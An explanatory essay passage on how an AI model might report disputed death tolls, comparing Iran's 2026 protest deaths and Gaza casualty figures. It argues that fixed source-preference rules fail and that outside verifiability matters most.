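> More than 3,000 people died, and the true number is probably much higher. Iran's government says 3,117, most of them security forces or bystanders. HRANA, a US-based rights group, had confirmed over 6,000 deaths by 27 January 2026, nearly all of them protesters, and was investigating about 17,000 more. Some estimates exceed 20,000, but I can't tell how many of those deaths anyone has confirmed.

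The answer gives the date of HRANA's count because the group was still adding to it. A model with web search should look for a newer count before replying.

### Would a fixed preference have worked?

A model that always preferred governments would have given Iran's death toll as 3,117, which was probably far too low. In Gaza the rule would have produced no answer, because Hamas's administration, which governed the territory, and Israel, a recognised state, could both count as the government. If the rule favoured recognised states, the model would have cast doubt, as Biden did, on a toll that proved too low. It would also have accepted the American and Israeli account of al-Ahli, which the evidence supports better than the ministry's.

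Preferring advocates would have worked somewhat better in Iran, but that preference alone would not have been enough to choose among 3,428, 6,000 and more than 20,000. In Gaza it would have led the model to Human Rights Watch's careful work on al-Ahli, but also to the physicians' claim of 62,413 deaths from starvation. Advocates on the other side were also wrong. A 2024 report by the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, questioned the ministry's count, and Spagat and colleagues cite it among the claims of an inflated count that their survey contradicts.

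Correcting each figure for its source's stake would have failed in Gaza too. The ministry had a reason to exaggerate, so a model might have lowered its total and moved further from the truth. Bodies under rubble and closed hospitals affected the count more than any wish for sympathy. In Iran, the official toll was probably wrong in the direction the government's interests would suggest.

The main difference between the two tolls is how much outsiders could check. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2025) surveyed the households of its Palestinian staff and matched the deaths they reported against the ministry's list by ID number, name and birth date. Researchers could test Iran's toll the same way if they had an official list with those details and could interview families without putting them in danger.
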